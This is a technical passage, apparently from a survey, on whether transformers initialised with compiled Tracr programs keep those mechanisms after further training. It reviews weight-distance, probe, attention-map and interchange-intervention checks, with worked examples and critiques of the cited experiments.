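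Friedman and colleagues studied a case where their Transformer Programs had failed to learn a solution that works for every sequence length. They set the attention heads by hand to read the right variables and apply the right matching rule, and they chose which variables the feed-forward layer would read. Training then found the remaining weights, which subtract a token's position from the sequence length. This suggests that the original difficulty was in choosing the right variables rather than in learning the arithmetic.

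### Copying a small trained network into a larger one

The known part can also come from a smaller network that has learned a useful subtask. A small experiment with the board game Domineering tested how much of such a network's representation survives further training of all the weights. In Domineering, two players take turns placing dominoes, one vertically and the other horizontally. The experiment used a 16 × 16 board.

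The experimenter divided the board into 16 sectors and trained a small transformer to predict the number of legal vertical moves minus the number of legal horizontal moves in each sector. The network also learned to evaluate positions and choose moves. The experimenter then copied it into the first three layers of a larger transformer, whose spare heads and neurons started with zero output weights, and trained the larger network only on the game, without further rewarding it for predicting the sector values.

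There were two controls, a large network with random initial weights and one that contained a small network trained without the sector task. Each version had three random seeds. After training, linear probes on the last of the copied layers explained these shares of the variation in the sector values:

| Large network | Share explained |
|---|---|
| Contains a network trained on the sectors | About 33% |
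| Random initial weights | About 28% |
| Contains a network trained without the sectors | Less than with random initial weights |

The last row is the more useful control because it shows that copying in an arbitrary trained network did not raise the score. The sector training must therefore account for the difference, but the gap was only five percentage points and shrank throughout training.

The experimenter could not tell whether the gap would disappear. One curve that fitted the data well predicted that it would fall to zero, and another predicted that some of it would remain. The experimenter guessed it would settle at a little over four points, but was unsure whether this remaining gap reflected a lasting difference in how the network represented the board or only slow forgetting. The training games were also of low quality. Probes are a further limitation here because they measure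 what a researcher can read from a network, not what the network uses.

This experiment is closer to compiled initialisation than the image experiments are, because training could change the copied weights. Its main lesson may be that little of what was copied survived training. The small network had learned to predict the sector values, but a linear readout from the same layers of the trained large network explained only a third of their variation.

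### Writing a program's variables into GPT-2

When Vergara-Browne and Soto distilled compiled programs into GPT-2, they minimised the sum of three losses with equal weights:

loss = L_CE + L_ALG + L_KL

L_CE measures error on the new task, and L_KL measures drift from the model's old behaviour on ordinary text. L_ALG uses a learned linear map from GPT-2's wide residual stream to the compiled model's narrow one. It averages, over the compiled model's layers, 1 minus the cosine similarity between the mapped activations and the compiled model's own.

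L_ALG alone would not make GPT-2 use these variables, because the model could store them in one part of the stream and calculate its answer in another. To prevent this, Vergara-Browne and Soto changed the stream after the last matched layer. They kept the part in the subspace that the map reads and replaced the rest with the corresponding part from another input in the batch. Suppose the subspace is the first of two dimensions, and two inputs have the activations (3, 5) and (1, 8). The model continues with (3, 8) and (1, 5) but still has to give the original answers, so it must calculate them from the first dimension.

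The table gives accuracy in percent for the injected model and for a baseline trained without L_ALG and without the swapping:

| Task | Test | Injected | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets | As in training | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| | Nearly balanced strings | 96.6 | 75.3 |
| | One more kind of bracket | 99.1 | 84.3 |
| Addition | As in training | 95.0 | 99.7 |
| | Carries that run through several digits | 47.8 | 49.1 |
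| | Four-digit numbers | 0.9 | 6.6 |
| | Decimals | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Counting x's | As in training | 99.2 | 99.8 |
| | Strings made up only of x's | 21.9 | 33.3 |
| | Three times the length | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| | Another letter in place of y | 4.6 | 3.0 |

The injection hardly affected the model's predictions on other text. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts a text, was 569.7 on a collection of Shakespeare before the injection and at most 572.4 afterwards. Vergara-Browne and Soto ran each experiment with a single seed, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

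They give two kinds of internal evidence that the program is present. First, the linear map decodes the residual stream into named variables from the source code. Second, adding noise to the subspace lowered accuracy much more than adding noise in random directions, so the model depends on that subspace for its answers.

This is better evidence that GPT-2 uses the program's variables than that it follows the program's steps. The swapping happens after a single layer, so it forces the answer to pass through the subspace there but does not control how earlier layers produced it. GPT-2 could calculate a count by a different method from the program's and write the result where L_ALG requires it.

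The failures on addition and counting make this a real possibility. A correct addition program should handle long carries as well as short ones, and a correct counter should handle a string of x's, as long as the strings stay within the length the compiler allowed for. Either the model stops representing the program's variables on such inputs, as Vergara-Browne and Soto suspect, or the subspace still holds the right count but the later layers never learned to turn unusually high counts into words. Decoding the subspace on the failed strings would show which is right.

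### Precise structure or only the scale of the weights

A model may learn faster from compiled weights than from random ones because of the weights' scale rather than the program they encode. Transformers are sensitive to the size of their initial weights, so any weights with a better scale could help.

*Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested for this in small transformers that had learned simple procedures from examples, such as matching brackets, repeating a sequence or removing duplicates. Each model was then fine-tuned on a different task, such as addition, sorting or finding an item in a long input. The evidence applies to compiled programs only by analogy, because these initial structures came from training. The paper also raises the idea of writing the structures directly into the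 initial weights, which would avoid generating millions of examples.

They damaged the pretrained weights in two ways before fine-tuning. Adding Gaussian noise tests whether the exact values matter. Shuffling the weights within each layer keeps every value, and therefore the overall scale, but destroys the arrangement. They scored the damaged models on a scale that can be written as

relative improvement = (damaged − random) / (intact − random)

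where each term is the performance after fine-tuning from those initial weights. If random weights lead to 20% accuracy, intact ones to 80% and shuffled ones to 35%, the score is 0.25, so a quarter of the benefit survives without the arrangement.

Performance fell steadily as the noise increased. Shuffling removed much of the benefit for addition and for finding an item, so those tasks depended on precise structure. Sorting and language modelling kept more of the benefit, which suggests that the scale of the weights explained part of their improvement.

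Shinnick and colleagues also found that copying less of a model can work better. When a model had been pretrained to repeat a sequence, copying all its weights gave 18.8% accuracy at finding an item, while copying only its attention layers gave 99.0%. The feed-forward layers had apparently learned something specific to the first task that interfered with the second. They also combined the attention layers of one pretrained model with the feed-forward layers of another. The combination scored at least 80% on all four tasks tested, whereas models that used only one kind of pretraining did poorly on at least one.

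Shuffling can be a misleading control for Tracr weights, because it can move their few large values to where they saturate attention on arbitrary positions. The shuffled network might then train worse than one with ordinary random weights, which would make the intact program look useful even if it contributed nothing. A fairer control is a different compiled program of the same size, like the b-counter that Jain and colleagues used.

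## What weight distances, attention maps and probes reveal

The quickest way to look for mechanism drift is to compare a compiled model's weights, activations or attention patterns before and after further training, or to train a probe to find the program's variables. These checks cannot show what the network uses, because they do not alter anything inside it to see whether its answer changes. The only direct evidence in this section is the attention maps that Jain and colleagues made of their fine-tuned Tracr models. The worked examples are arithmetic on compiled programs, and the other experiments provide only analogous evidence because their networks were not compiled and learned everything from data.

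### Large weight changes that alter nothing

The usual weight distance is the Frobenius norm of the difference between the old and new weights, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Even in a single attention head, this distance can be large when the program is preserved and small when it is compressed or replaced.

The selector of the count program fits into a two-by-two matrix if "any letter" counts as one input. The rows stand for the receiving position (any letter, the constant 1) and the columns for the attended position ("a", BOS). Suppose the head stores these scores as a product of query and key weights:

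```
  queries       keys          scores
| 10   0 |   | 10   0 |     | 100    0 |
|  0  10 | × |  0  10 |  =  |   0  100 |
```

Doubling the queries and halving the keys gives

```
| 20   0 |   |  5   0 |     | 100    0 |
|  0  20 | × |  0   5 |  =  |   0  100 |
```

The weights have moved by about 15.8, compared with an original norm of 20, but every score and every answer is unchanged. In contrast, changing only the query weight for BOS in the first version, from 10 to 10.1, moves the weights by just 0.1 but raises the BOS score by 1, which is enough to change the answer for "banana" from 3 to 1.

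*Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) gives the rule for the same exchange of scale between a head's value and output matrices. The exchange also works between the weights into and out of a ReLU unit, since ReLU(cx) = c · ReLU(x) for any positive c.

Weights that compute the same function can also train differently, as Kim (2026) proves for standard optimisers in *Same Function, Different Trajectory*. Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate, regardless of the weight's size. A compiled score of 100 could be 10 × 10 or 100 × 1. If both factors rise by 0.001, the score rises by about 0.02 in the first case and 0.10 in the second. The way a compiler splits a selector between two matrices may therefore affect how fast the selector drifts. In one of Kim's experiments, rescaling the matrix pairs of a 124-million-parameter model barely changed its loss at the point where training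 resumed, but its final perplexity was 3.78 higher than the control's.

One remedy is to compare the query-key product instead of the separate matrices. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) identifies this product as the quantity that matters to the function, which can stay the same even when the lengths of keys and the angles between them change. Kim instead rescales each pair so that its two matrices have the same norm, which turns 20 and 5 back into 10 and 10. This corrects only for scale, whereas the product is also unchanged when a head rotates its queries and keys together. Both remedies still understate the effect of the 0.1 change.

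Changes to unused parts of a model can also increase the weight distance. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) examined a small transformer trained to process brackets. Removing either of two heads barely changed its loss, although their weights were about as large as those of active heads. Weights like these differed between training runs because nothing constrained them to match. The weights of spare heads in a compiled model could also change during further training while the program stayed intact.

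A weight distance of zero does not show that the model still uses a component. In the experiment that turned digits into 1s, the identity path was idle even though its weights had not changed.

### A program that leaves its axes

Because a compiled model starts with one variable per axis, the simplest check on its activations is to read `is_a` from its own dimension. A rotation of the residual stream defeats this check. Suppose the first of two dimensions holds `is_a` and the second holds the embedding of "a", and the stream turns by 45 degrees:

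| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward layer writes `is_a` as | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Embedding writes "a" as | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| Stream at an "a" | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
| Head's reading weights | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Head's reading at an "a" | 1 | 1 |

The program works exactly as before, but the dimension that used to hold `is_a` is now 0 at every letter, so the variable seems to have vanished.

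*Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) explains that the matrices reading the residual stream can absorb a rotation of it, and that only normalisation can prevent this. *ARO* (2026) shows that RMSNorm, a common normalisation that rescales a vector without subtracting its mean, does not prevent it. Tracr models have no normalisation, so their matrices can also absorb stretching or skewing of the stream.

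A researcher can undo a rotation with a method called orthogonal Procrustes. It takes the activations of both networks on the same inputs and finds the rotation that brings one set closest to the other. McCann applied it to two checkpoints from one training run of Pythia-70m, a small language model. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder on one checkpoint's activations and measured how well it could reconstruct the other's. The score was explained variance, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average:

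| Test, at layer 3 | Explained variance |
|---|---|
| Same checkpoint | 0.91 |
| Other checkpoint, as it is | −0.86 |
| Other checkpoint, after one rotation | 0.73 |

Without the fitted rotation, the second row would look like strong evidence that the model had replaced its features. If this rotation turned every direction by the same angle, that angle would be about 44 degrees, compared with 90 for a typical random rotation.

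McCann calls this result a single data point. The checkpoints were also far apart, at steps 3,000 and 143,000, so the model learned a great deal between them. In the bracket model, between steps 30,000 and 58,000, the autoencoder scored 0.90 to 0.95 without alignment and 0.98 to 0.999 with it. A compiled model starts with a working solution, so its residual stream may rotate as little as the bracket model's did, but none of these experiments measured that.

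Procrustes can help separate a rotated program from a compressed one, because a rotation preserves the angles between variables. If `is_a` and the embedding of "a" started at right angles and now share a direction, no rotation will line them up with their old positions. However, a harmless skew would produce the same poor fit. A good fit can also mislead, because a rotation of a 14-dimensional stream has 91 adjustable numbers and can fit a handful of strings by chance. Fitting the rotation on one set of strings and testing it on another helps detect this.

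### The same information in another subspace

*Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) compares networks by their algorithmic cores, which are small sets of directions that are both necessary and sufficient for a task. Schiffman finds a core by looking for directions along which the activations vary a lot and to which the output is sensitive. The model must still perform well when only the core is kept, and its performance must fall to about chance when the core is removed.

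Schiffman trained three one-layer transformers, starting from different random weights, to predict the next state of a four-state Markov chain, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. The cosine similarity between their weights was close to zero. Each network had a three-dimensional core in its 64-dimensional residual stream, and these cores lay at angles of 75 to 90 degrees to one another. But canonical correlation analysis, which finds combinations of one network's activations that rise and fall with combinations of another's, gave a correlation of about 0.99.

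Both figures are less surprising than they seem. Random three-dimensional subspaces of a 64-dimensional space are also nearly orthogonal. Because the chain has only four states, any network that distinguishes them can represent them as four points spanning three dimensions, and a linear map can always turn one such set of points into another. The high correlation shows that the networks held the same information, but they could have calculated their predictions differently. Two letter counters would match in the same way if both held the right count, even if they had counted differently.

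Schiffman also followed networks that learned addition modulo 53. Their cores grew from about 15 dimensions to 50 when training continued with weight decay, but stayed compact without it. The number of dimensions that were enough to perform the task hardly changed, while the number that had to be removed to break it rose sharply. The networks had apparently developed many redundant copies of the same computation.

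Weight decay may not compress a compiled program, because a squared penalty can be smaller when a weight is split into copies. One weight of 1 has a penalty of 1, while two weights of 1/2 add up to the same value but have a total penalty of only 1/2. If spare dimensions are available, the program might end up in more dimensions than it started with, so it would be neither preserved, compressed nor replaced.

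### What a changed attention map can mean

To compare attention maps, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) used the Kullback-Leibler divergence in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*. Ma and colleagues used the same measure to track their inserted patterns. If p is the old attention weight on a position and q the new one, the divergence for one receiving position is

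Σ p ln(p/q)

Li and colleagues averaged this over receiving positions and test inputs.

When attention is saturated, the order of the two maps greatly affects the divergence. Suppose the counting head learns to attend to the n's in "banana" as well, so six positions share its attention instead of four. With the old map as p, the divergence is ln(6/4), or 0.41. With the new map as p, it is about 33, because the old map gave the n's a weight of only about 10⁻⁴⁴. Comparisons of a compiled selector with a trained one should therefore state the order.

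Li and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of four language models on sentiment classification, translation and question answering. The layers whose attention changed most did not necessarily have the most components important to the task. A large change in attention may therefore have little effect on a compiled program.

A head's attention map can also stay exactly the same while the computation around it changes. Changing only the embedding of "n" can make the fraction program count n's as well, without changing the attention map. Jain and colleagues' wrapped counters kept attending to the a's while giving new answers. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025), a GPT-2 head kept a very similar pattern after fine-tuning on a number-comparison task, so the researchers had to examine the head's output to explain the model's improvement.

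### Heads that swap jobs

A different head can also take over a function during training. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, studied how Pythia-1b matches a verb to its subject, as in "the keys to the cabinet are". The model got 99% of test pairs right by step 2,000 and 95% at the end of training. Early on, two heads in layer 15 carried the subject's number to the verb, but by step 18,000 a head in layer 13 had become the most important. Of the 21 neurons most responsible for processing the subject at that step, 18 were still in the corresponding set at the end of training. These neurons changed less than those Wilam followed in a code model, even though the route from them to the answer had changed.

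A head can lose its attention pattern and still be part of the circuit. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) tracked induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. In three language models, the first heads to do this and the final ones overlapped by only about one third. Some of the lost heads had started attending to the first token, and removing them in Pythia-1B no longer hurt the model's ability to continue repeated sequences.

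In another model, OLMoE, one head's attention to the copied position fell from 156 times the chance level to the chance level. Removing the head still cut accuracy by 3.1 percentage points, from a baseline of only about 4 to 5%. The head had switched to finding earlier copies of the current token, another step of the same circuit. Only one of the three models had heads that switched this way, so it is unclear how common this is.

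Further training does not always change which heads perform a task. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports that a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 kept the same five induction heads when training moved to a similar collection of web text. Even when the heads change, the algorithm may stay the same. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) found that heads joined and left a circuit for choosing the right name in a sentence, without a dramatic shift in the algorithm. A compiled selector that moved to another head would be a similar case, because the algorithm would be unchanged.

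Some tasks also allow many different attention maps. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied bracket prediction. They proved that, under certain assumptions about the first layer, a two-layer transformer needs only to make the effects of matching brackets cancel out, which even uniform attention can do. Their trained models reached high accuracy with widely varying maps, most of which did not show the intuitive pattern, where each position attends to the last unmatched opening bracket.

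In other bracket models, however, the attention map did point to the right mechanism. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, found that closing brackets put at least 98% of their attention on the matching opening bracket. An intervention confirmed that the models relied on this connection. Blocking it lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 when a random connection was blocked.

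### Variables that a probe can read but the model does not use

A linear probe learns which direction to read, so it can still find a variable after the representation has been rotated. If the compiled program survives further training, a new probe should read `is_a` or the count as well as before. However, the probe may also succeed when the network no longer uses those variables.

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained transformers to find one digit of a number N written in base B, with D giving the digit's place. The formula is

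⌊N / Bᴰ⌋ mod B

which suggests computing Bᴰ, then dividing, rounding down and taking the remainder. The models were 99.8% accurate on unfamiliar combinations of N and B. At the position of D, probes explained all the variation in Bᴰ and 96% of the variation in the quotient, so the models seemed to follow the formula.

Darade and Thorat then replaced what the output positions read from that position with values from another problem. No answer changed when the other problem differed only in N or only in B, but when it differed only in D, the model gave the other problem's answer 99.8% of the time. The output positions therefore used only D from there, even though a probe could read a quotient that depended on all three numbers. This rules out one route by which the quotient could have reached the output, and a broader search suggested that the three inputs mostly combined later, at the output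 positions.

The same gap appeared in Sharma and colleagues' bracket models, where probes could read how deeply brackets were nested, but removing the directions they had found barely affected accuracy. Further tests suggested that those directions may still have helped to form the attention pattern. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), a probe read the number of objects in an image with about 90% accuracy from a summary token in a vision transformer's middle layers, but replacing that token's activations there did not change the model's answer.

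### Controls for probes

A control task tests how much of a probe's success comes from the probe itself. Hewitt and Liang introduced the method, and *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes it for parts of speech. Each word gets a random label, which it keeps wherever it appears, and a second probe learns these labels. Selectivity is the real probe's accuracy minus the control probe's. If accuracy is 95% on real parts of speech and 90% on random labels, the real probe may mostly be memorising words.

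In a compiled letter counter, a probe for `is_a` would have a selectivity of zero, because the one-hot embeddings let a linear probe learn any labelling of the letters perfectly. The probe would still score 100% if the feed-forward layer stopped marking the a's. Probing that layer's output separately would avoid this problem.

The second control is a network with random weights. An untrained transformer spreads its attention almost evenly, so its heads already output a rough average of the letters, and a probe may be able to read the fraction of a's from that average. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025), a probe for drug-likeness scored 0.586 on a trained molecule-designing network and 0.581 on an untrained one. Darade and Thorat could also read much of their formula from an untrained network. For the quotient, training closed at most about a third of the gap between the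 untrained score and a perfect one.

The compiled model is a poor baseline for probes because its variables are readable by design. A better baseline is a randomly initialised network of the same shape, probed both before and after it trains on the new task. If a probe can read the count equally well from that network, finding the count in the compiled model after further training is not evidence that the program survived.

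A failed probe is weak evidence too. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that it shows only that a linear readout did not work at the place tested. For example, a single number apparently encodes the target position in Lindner and colleagues' compressed sorting model. A linear probe could read that number, but it could not pick out "position 3", because positions 2 and 4 lie on either side.

The table summarises how each check can raise a false alarm, by suggesting a change when the program is intact, or miss a real change.

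| Check | Outcome it can help detect | False alarm | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between weights | Preserved, if no weight has moved | Doubled queries with halved keys; drifting spare heads | A change of 0.1 that unbalances saturated attention |
| Distance between query-key products | Preserved or changed selector | Rotated residual stream | Later layers stop using the head |
| Reading a variable's original dimension | Preserved in its original place | Rotated residual stream | The variable is still there but unused |
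| Activations after the best rotation | Preserved but rotated; a poor fit suggests compressed or replaced | Harmless skew of the stream | Same information, used differently |
| Correlation between cores | Same information in a new subspace | Variable changed from one-hot to a single number | Another algorithm with the same variables |
| Attention maps | Preserved or changed selector | Another head has taken over the same step | "n" now counts as "a", with the same map |
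| Linear probe | Variable still readable after rotation or compression | Variable stored in a form the probe cannot read | Variable readable but no longer used |

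## Testing whether the trained model still runs the program

A stronger check is to change an input or an internal value and compare the network's new output with what the program would output after the same change. None of the experiments in this section ran this check on a compiled transformer after further training. Some used unchanged compiled weights, and the rest used networks that had learned their weights, so they provide evidence only by analogy about how a compiled mechanism changes under further training.

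### Inputs on which two algorithms disagree

The easiest test uses inputs on which two algorithms give different answers. Jain and colleagues had designed the shortcut in their letter counters, so they knew that uncorrelated strings would expose it.

When further training replaces the compiled program with another mechanism, nobody knows in advance which inputs would reveal the change. A researcher can test a very small model on every possible input. There are only 1,092 strings of one to six letters from the alphabet a, b and n, but about 3.5 billion strings of 20 letters. Suppose the replacement counts correctly up to 14 a's and fails above that. Only about 1 in 6,000 random 20-letter strings has 15 or more a's, so a test on 1,000 random strings would miss the fault about 85% of the time. Drawing equal numbers of strings for each possible count of a's would find it quickly, but another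 replacement might fail depending on something else, such as where the a's appear.

### Swapping a count from one run into another

Different algorithms can give the same output on every input. For example, suppose a program subtracts the number of b's in a string from the number of a's. One network could count each letter separately and then subtract. Another could give every "a" the value 1 and every "b" the value −1, and add up the values. Only the first network has a variable for the number of a's.

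An interchange intervention tests for that variable by copying it from one run into another:

1. Define a map from the program's variables to places in the network. In the compiled model, the number of a's has its own dimension of the residual stream.
2. Run the network on a source string, "banana", and record the value in that dimension, which is 3.
3. Run the network on a base string, "abbnnn". Replace the 1 in that dimension with the recorded 3, and let the later layers continue.
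4. Make the same replacement in the program and compare the two outputs.

| Run of the program | Number of a's | Number of b's | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source, "banana" | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Base, "abbnnn" | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Base, with the source's number of a's | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The right result, 1, is not the answer to either string, so a network cannot pass by repeating one of its original answers.

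Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these tests that the network passes:

accuracy = (1/|D|) Σ [N(b; V′ from s) = P(b; V from s)]

D is a set of pairs (b, s) of base and source inputs, P is the program, N is the network, and V′ is the place in the network that the map assigns to the variable V. The bracket equals 1 if the two outputs match and 0 otherwise.

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) points out that this measure is the same as ordinary accuracy if the base and the source are always the same input. Even when pairs of six-letter strings are chosen at random, about 24% have the same number of a's in both strings. On these pairs the swap should change nothing, so a network that ignores the variable passes. The scores below therefore use only pairs with different numbers of a's.

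### What each outcome would score

A preserved program scores 100% with the compiler's own map unless the residual stream has rotated, in which case it can fail. For example, if the dimensions for the two counts have rotated by 45 degrees, swapping the dimension that originally held the count of a's copies the source's whole answer instead of only its count of a's. The result is then right only when both strings have the same number of b's.

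Compression causes a different problem. Suppose a narrower stream stores the number of a's along (1, 0) and the number of b's along the overlapping direction (0.6, 0.8). The base run then holds (2.2, 1.6) and the source run holds (3.6, 0.8). A later layer with reading weights (1, −2) still subtracts correctly, giving −1 and 2. But swapping the first coordinate gives (3.6, 1.6) and an output of 0.4 instead of 1, because the swap also copies the contribution of the source's b count to that coordinate. No rotation fixes this for every pair of runs, because the two directions are not at right angles. Swapping with a linear map that accounts for the overlap changes the base run to (4.2, 1.6), which gives the correct output of 1.

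For random six-letter strings of a, b and n, with outputs rounded to whole numbers, the scores would be:

| Outcome | Compiler's map | Best rotation | Linear map that allows for overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserved in place | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Preserved, but turned by 45 degrees | 23% | 100% | 100% |
| Compressed into overlapping directions | 23% | Below 100% | 100% |
| Replaced by adding up 1s and −1s | 0% | At least 23% | At least 23% |

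The replaced network can reach 23% because a search can always find the direction that encodes the network's final answer. A partial score is therefore weak evidence that part of the program survived.

A model with a wrapper that adds 2 to the output would score 0% with the compiler's map, although the circuit beneath the wrapper is intact. Adding 2 to the program's output would raise the score to 100%, so a researcher who suspects a wrapper should also test the revised program.

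A perfect score for one variable shows that the later layers use it as the program does, but not how the earlier layers computed it. Testing the whole program means repeating the swaps for each variable, including the attention share from which the network calculates the count.

### Maps that pass too easily

Training may change where the network stores a variable, so researchers often search for it. The method in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) learns a rotation of the activations and swaps values in the rotated space. If every swap produces the same output as the matching swap in the program, the program counts as a perfect description of the network at that level of detail.

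A more flexible search can find a match to the program even when the network does not run it. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that a suitable map between a network and an algorithm always exists. Its experiments compare maps of increasing complexity, from leaving the activations unchanged to passing them through a reversible neural network. The flexible maps found matches even in networks that could not do the task.

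If the map is flexible enough, a network that has memorised the answer to every string could pass the test without counting the a's. Its activations identify the string, so the map could do the counting. To set the number of a's to three in the run on "abbnnn", the map could replace the activations with those for "aaabbn", and the network would output its memorised answer for that string, 1.

Compiled initialisation makes this easier to guard against because the correct map is known before training. A researcher can try that map first, then a rotation, and then more flexible maps only if needed. Running the same search with a wrong program and with an untrained network shows how much of the score comes from the search.

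### A carry circuit in a trained network

In *Do Transformers Learn What Theory Predicts?* (KR 2026), Lu, Schmidt and Zhao used such a search on transformers trained from random weights to add 1 to a binary number. For each output bit, the prescribed program copies the input bit, sets a carry to 1 if all the lower bits are 1, and outputs 1 if exactly one of those two values is 1. In 1011, for example, the second bit from the left is 0 and both lower bits are 1, so the carry and the output bit are both 1, and the full answer is 1100. Swapping in a carry of 0 should change that output bit to 0.

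For each variable, Lu and colleagues looked for a single direction at four places in a two-layer network. They fitted each rotation on 2,000 pairs of inputs and tested it on 1,000 others. For 16-bit numbers, the accuracies in percent were:

| Place of the swap | Copied bit | Carry | Output bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first attention layer | 98 | 53 | 52 |
| After the first feed-forward layer | 83 | 96 | 59 |
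| After the second attention layer | 72 | 69 | 64 |
| After the second feed-forward layer | 66 | 92 | 97 |

Each column's highest score is where the program implies it should be. When Lu and colleagues changed the program's last step to "and" or "or", the output bit's score fell to 52% or 54%. The correct program scored about 50% on an untrained network. They also tested a network trained to subtract 1, which has to copy bits too but needs a different carry rule. There, the copied bit scored 97% and the carry 54%.

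Linear probes could read all three variables with at least 97% accuracy, but swapping values along the probes' directions scored only 68% to 82%.

The reported 92% for the carry after the second feed-forward layer is hard to explain. Only the output step remains at that point, and it is linear apart from any normalisation. If the copied bit and the carry are both 0 in one input and both 1 in another, the output bit is 0 for both inputs, and swapping the carry in either direction should change it to 1. But with a linear readout, the two swaps change the output score by equal and opposite amounts, so at most one of them can work. The same applies to pairs of inputs where the copied bit and the carry differ. This limits the figure to about 75%.

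Long carries are also rare. Only two of the 65,536 16-bit inputs have a carry into the top bit. For 24-bit numbers, Lu and colleagues drew a pool of 50,000 inputs from about 16.8 million, so the expected number with such a carry in the pool is 0.006. They do not mention generating more. A network that could not compute very long carries could pass nearly every test on that pool, including the ordinary accuracy test. These problems make the paper more useful as a design for a test than as evidence that transformers learn the whole circuit.

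Lu and colleagues repeated the test at checkpoints during training and found that the 16-bit networks had memorised their training data by about step 1,800, while all the scores stayed near chance until about step 12,500. The scores for the copied bit, the carry and the output bit then rose in that order over about 6,000 steps. In a compiled model, the same scores would start at 100%, and the first to fall would show which program step training changed first.

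### Two compiled programs with identical answers

*Same Function, Different Mechanism* (Lžičař, 2026) uses Tracr to compile two programs that mark every "b" directly after an "a". The direct program checks both letters in one rule. The decomposed program checks separately whether the previous letter is "a" and whether the current letter is "b", then combines the results. The two models agree at all 98 positions in the 30 possible strings of a's and b's that are one to four letters long, so their outputs on these strings can't distinguish them.

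Lžičař instead intervened on intermediate steps in each model. If a component outputs the vector h, the intervention changes it to

h + α₁(h · u₁)u₁ + α₂(h · u₂)u₂

where u₁ and u₂ are two directions at right angles, and α₁ and α₂ are independent gains. Setting both gains to −1 removes everything the component writes along those directions. Removing the two directions that the compiler had assigned to a step changed 17 of the 98 outputs.

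Lžičař then asked which pairs of directions could account for this effect on the logits. For each candidate pair, the test measured how small changes in the two gains affected the logits, fitted the gains on three quarters of the strings, and predicted the effect on the rest. The table gives the error relative to the size of the effect:

| Intermediate step | Compiler's pair | Best wrong pair of named features | Best of 500 random pairs | Typical random pair |
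|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct: previous letter | 0 | 0.691 | 0.057 | 0.601 |
| Decomposed: previous letter | 0 | 0.691 | 0.030 | 0.606 |
| Decomposed: current letter is "b" | Almost 0 | 0.674 | 0.058 | 0.674 |
| Decomposed: previous letter is "a" | Almost 0 | 0.691 | 0.009 | 0.586 |

The near-zero errors mainly show that the logits respond linearly to the gains, because the effect came from removing the same two directions. The failure of the other named features is more informative, although the best random pairs came fairly close.

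The controls show that the test's result depends heavily on the choice of intervention. At the final output step, all 500 random pairs of directions did as well as the compiler's pair, probably because a yes-or-no step writes only two different vectors, and almost any two gains can fit two responses. When Lžičař allowed the directions in each pair to mix freely, which takes four gains instead of two, at least 99.8% of the random pairs matched the compiler's pair at three of the four intermediate steps.

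The method therefore detected the compiler's variables inside each model, but it did not determine which of the two programs an unlabelled model ran. Using it on a retrained model would require candidate programs and a justified choice of intervention. Lžičař says the method neither identifies a mechanism from predictions alone nor discovers circuits automatically.

Another of Lžičař's measures is the number of independent small changes a mechanism allows in its predictions. For addition modulo 5, a mechanism with a separate table entry for each question allows 100, while one with a single shared rule allows 4. Networks with these two designs gave exactly these counts whether or not they had been trained. The architecture and the permitted changes determined the counts, so they could not be used to identify which algorithm training had produced.

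### Comparing algorithms without naming them

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* does not need a candidate program. It defines two descriptions of an algorithm as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Fewer networks count as equivalent as the descriptions become more detailed, from all networks that give the same answers when a description covers only inputs and outputs, to only identical networks when it includes every weight.

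The test approximates this definition with samples. To compare networks A and B, it makes variants of each by changing parts that do not affect the output. It then uses linear maps to check whether A's activations are closer to those of its own variant than to B's, and does the same for B. If the two networks share an algorithm, their own variants should be closer only about half the time. After n rounds of two comparisons, with s comparisons won by a network's own variant, the score is

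1 − |s/n − 1|

It is 1 if own variants win half the comparisons and 0 if they win all of them.

For the six list-checking RASP programs discussed earlier, the average score of 0.43 between different sorting programs means on this scale that a program's own variants win about 79% of comparisons. The score of 0.01 between sorting and counting programs means that they win more than 99%. Pairs of networks that implemented the same program had significantly high scores, so the test could distinguish between different programs that solve the same task.

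The test was also consistent with earlier findings on language models completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Earlier researchers had found one circuit for this in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. The test's scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them.

This score could mislead when comparing a compiled model before and after further training. Tracr leaves few spare parts to change, so a variant might have exactly the same activations as the original. The variant would then always be closer to the original than the trained model is, and the score would be 0 even if the trained model still ran the program. Networks distilled from the same source program would give more useful variants.

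### Rewriting a trained network as a program

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) recover a program from the network instead of testing a proposed one. They write the recovered program in D-RASP, a dialect of RASP whose attention uses the same softmax as a real transformer.

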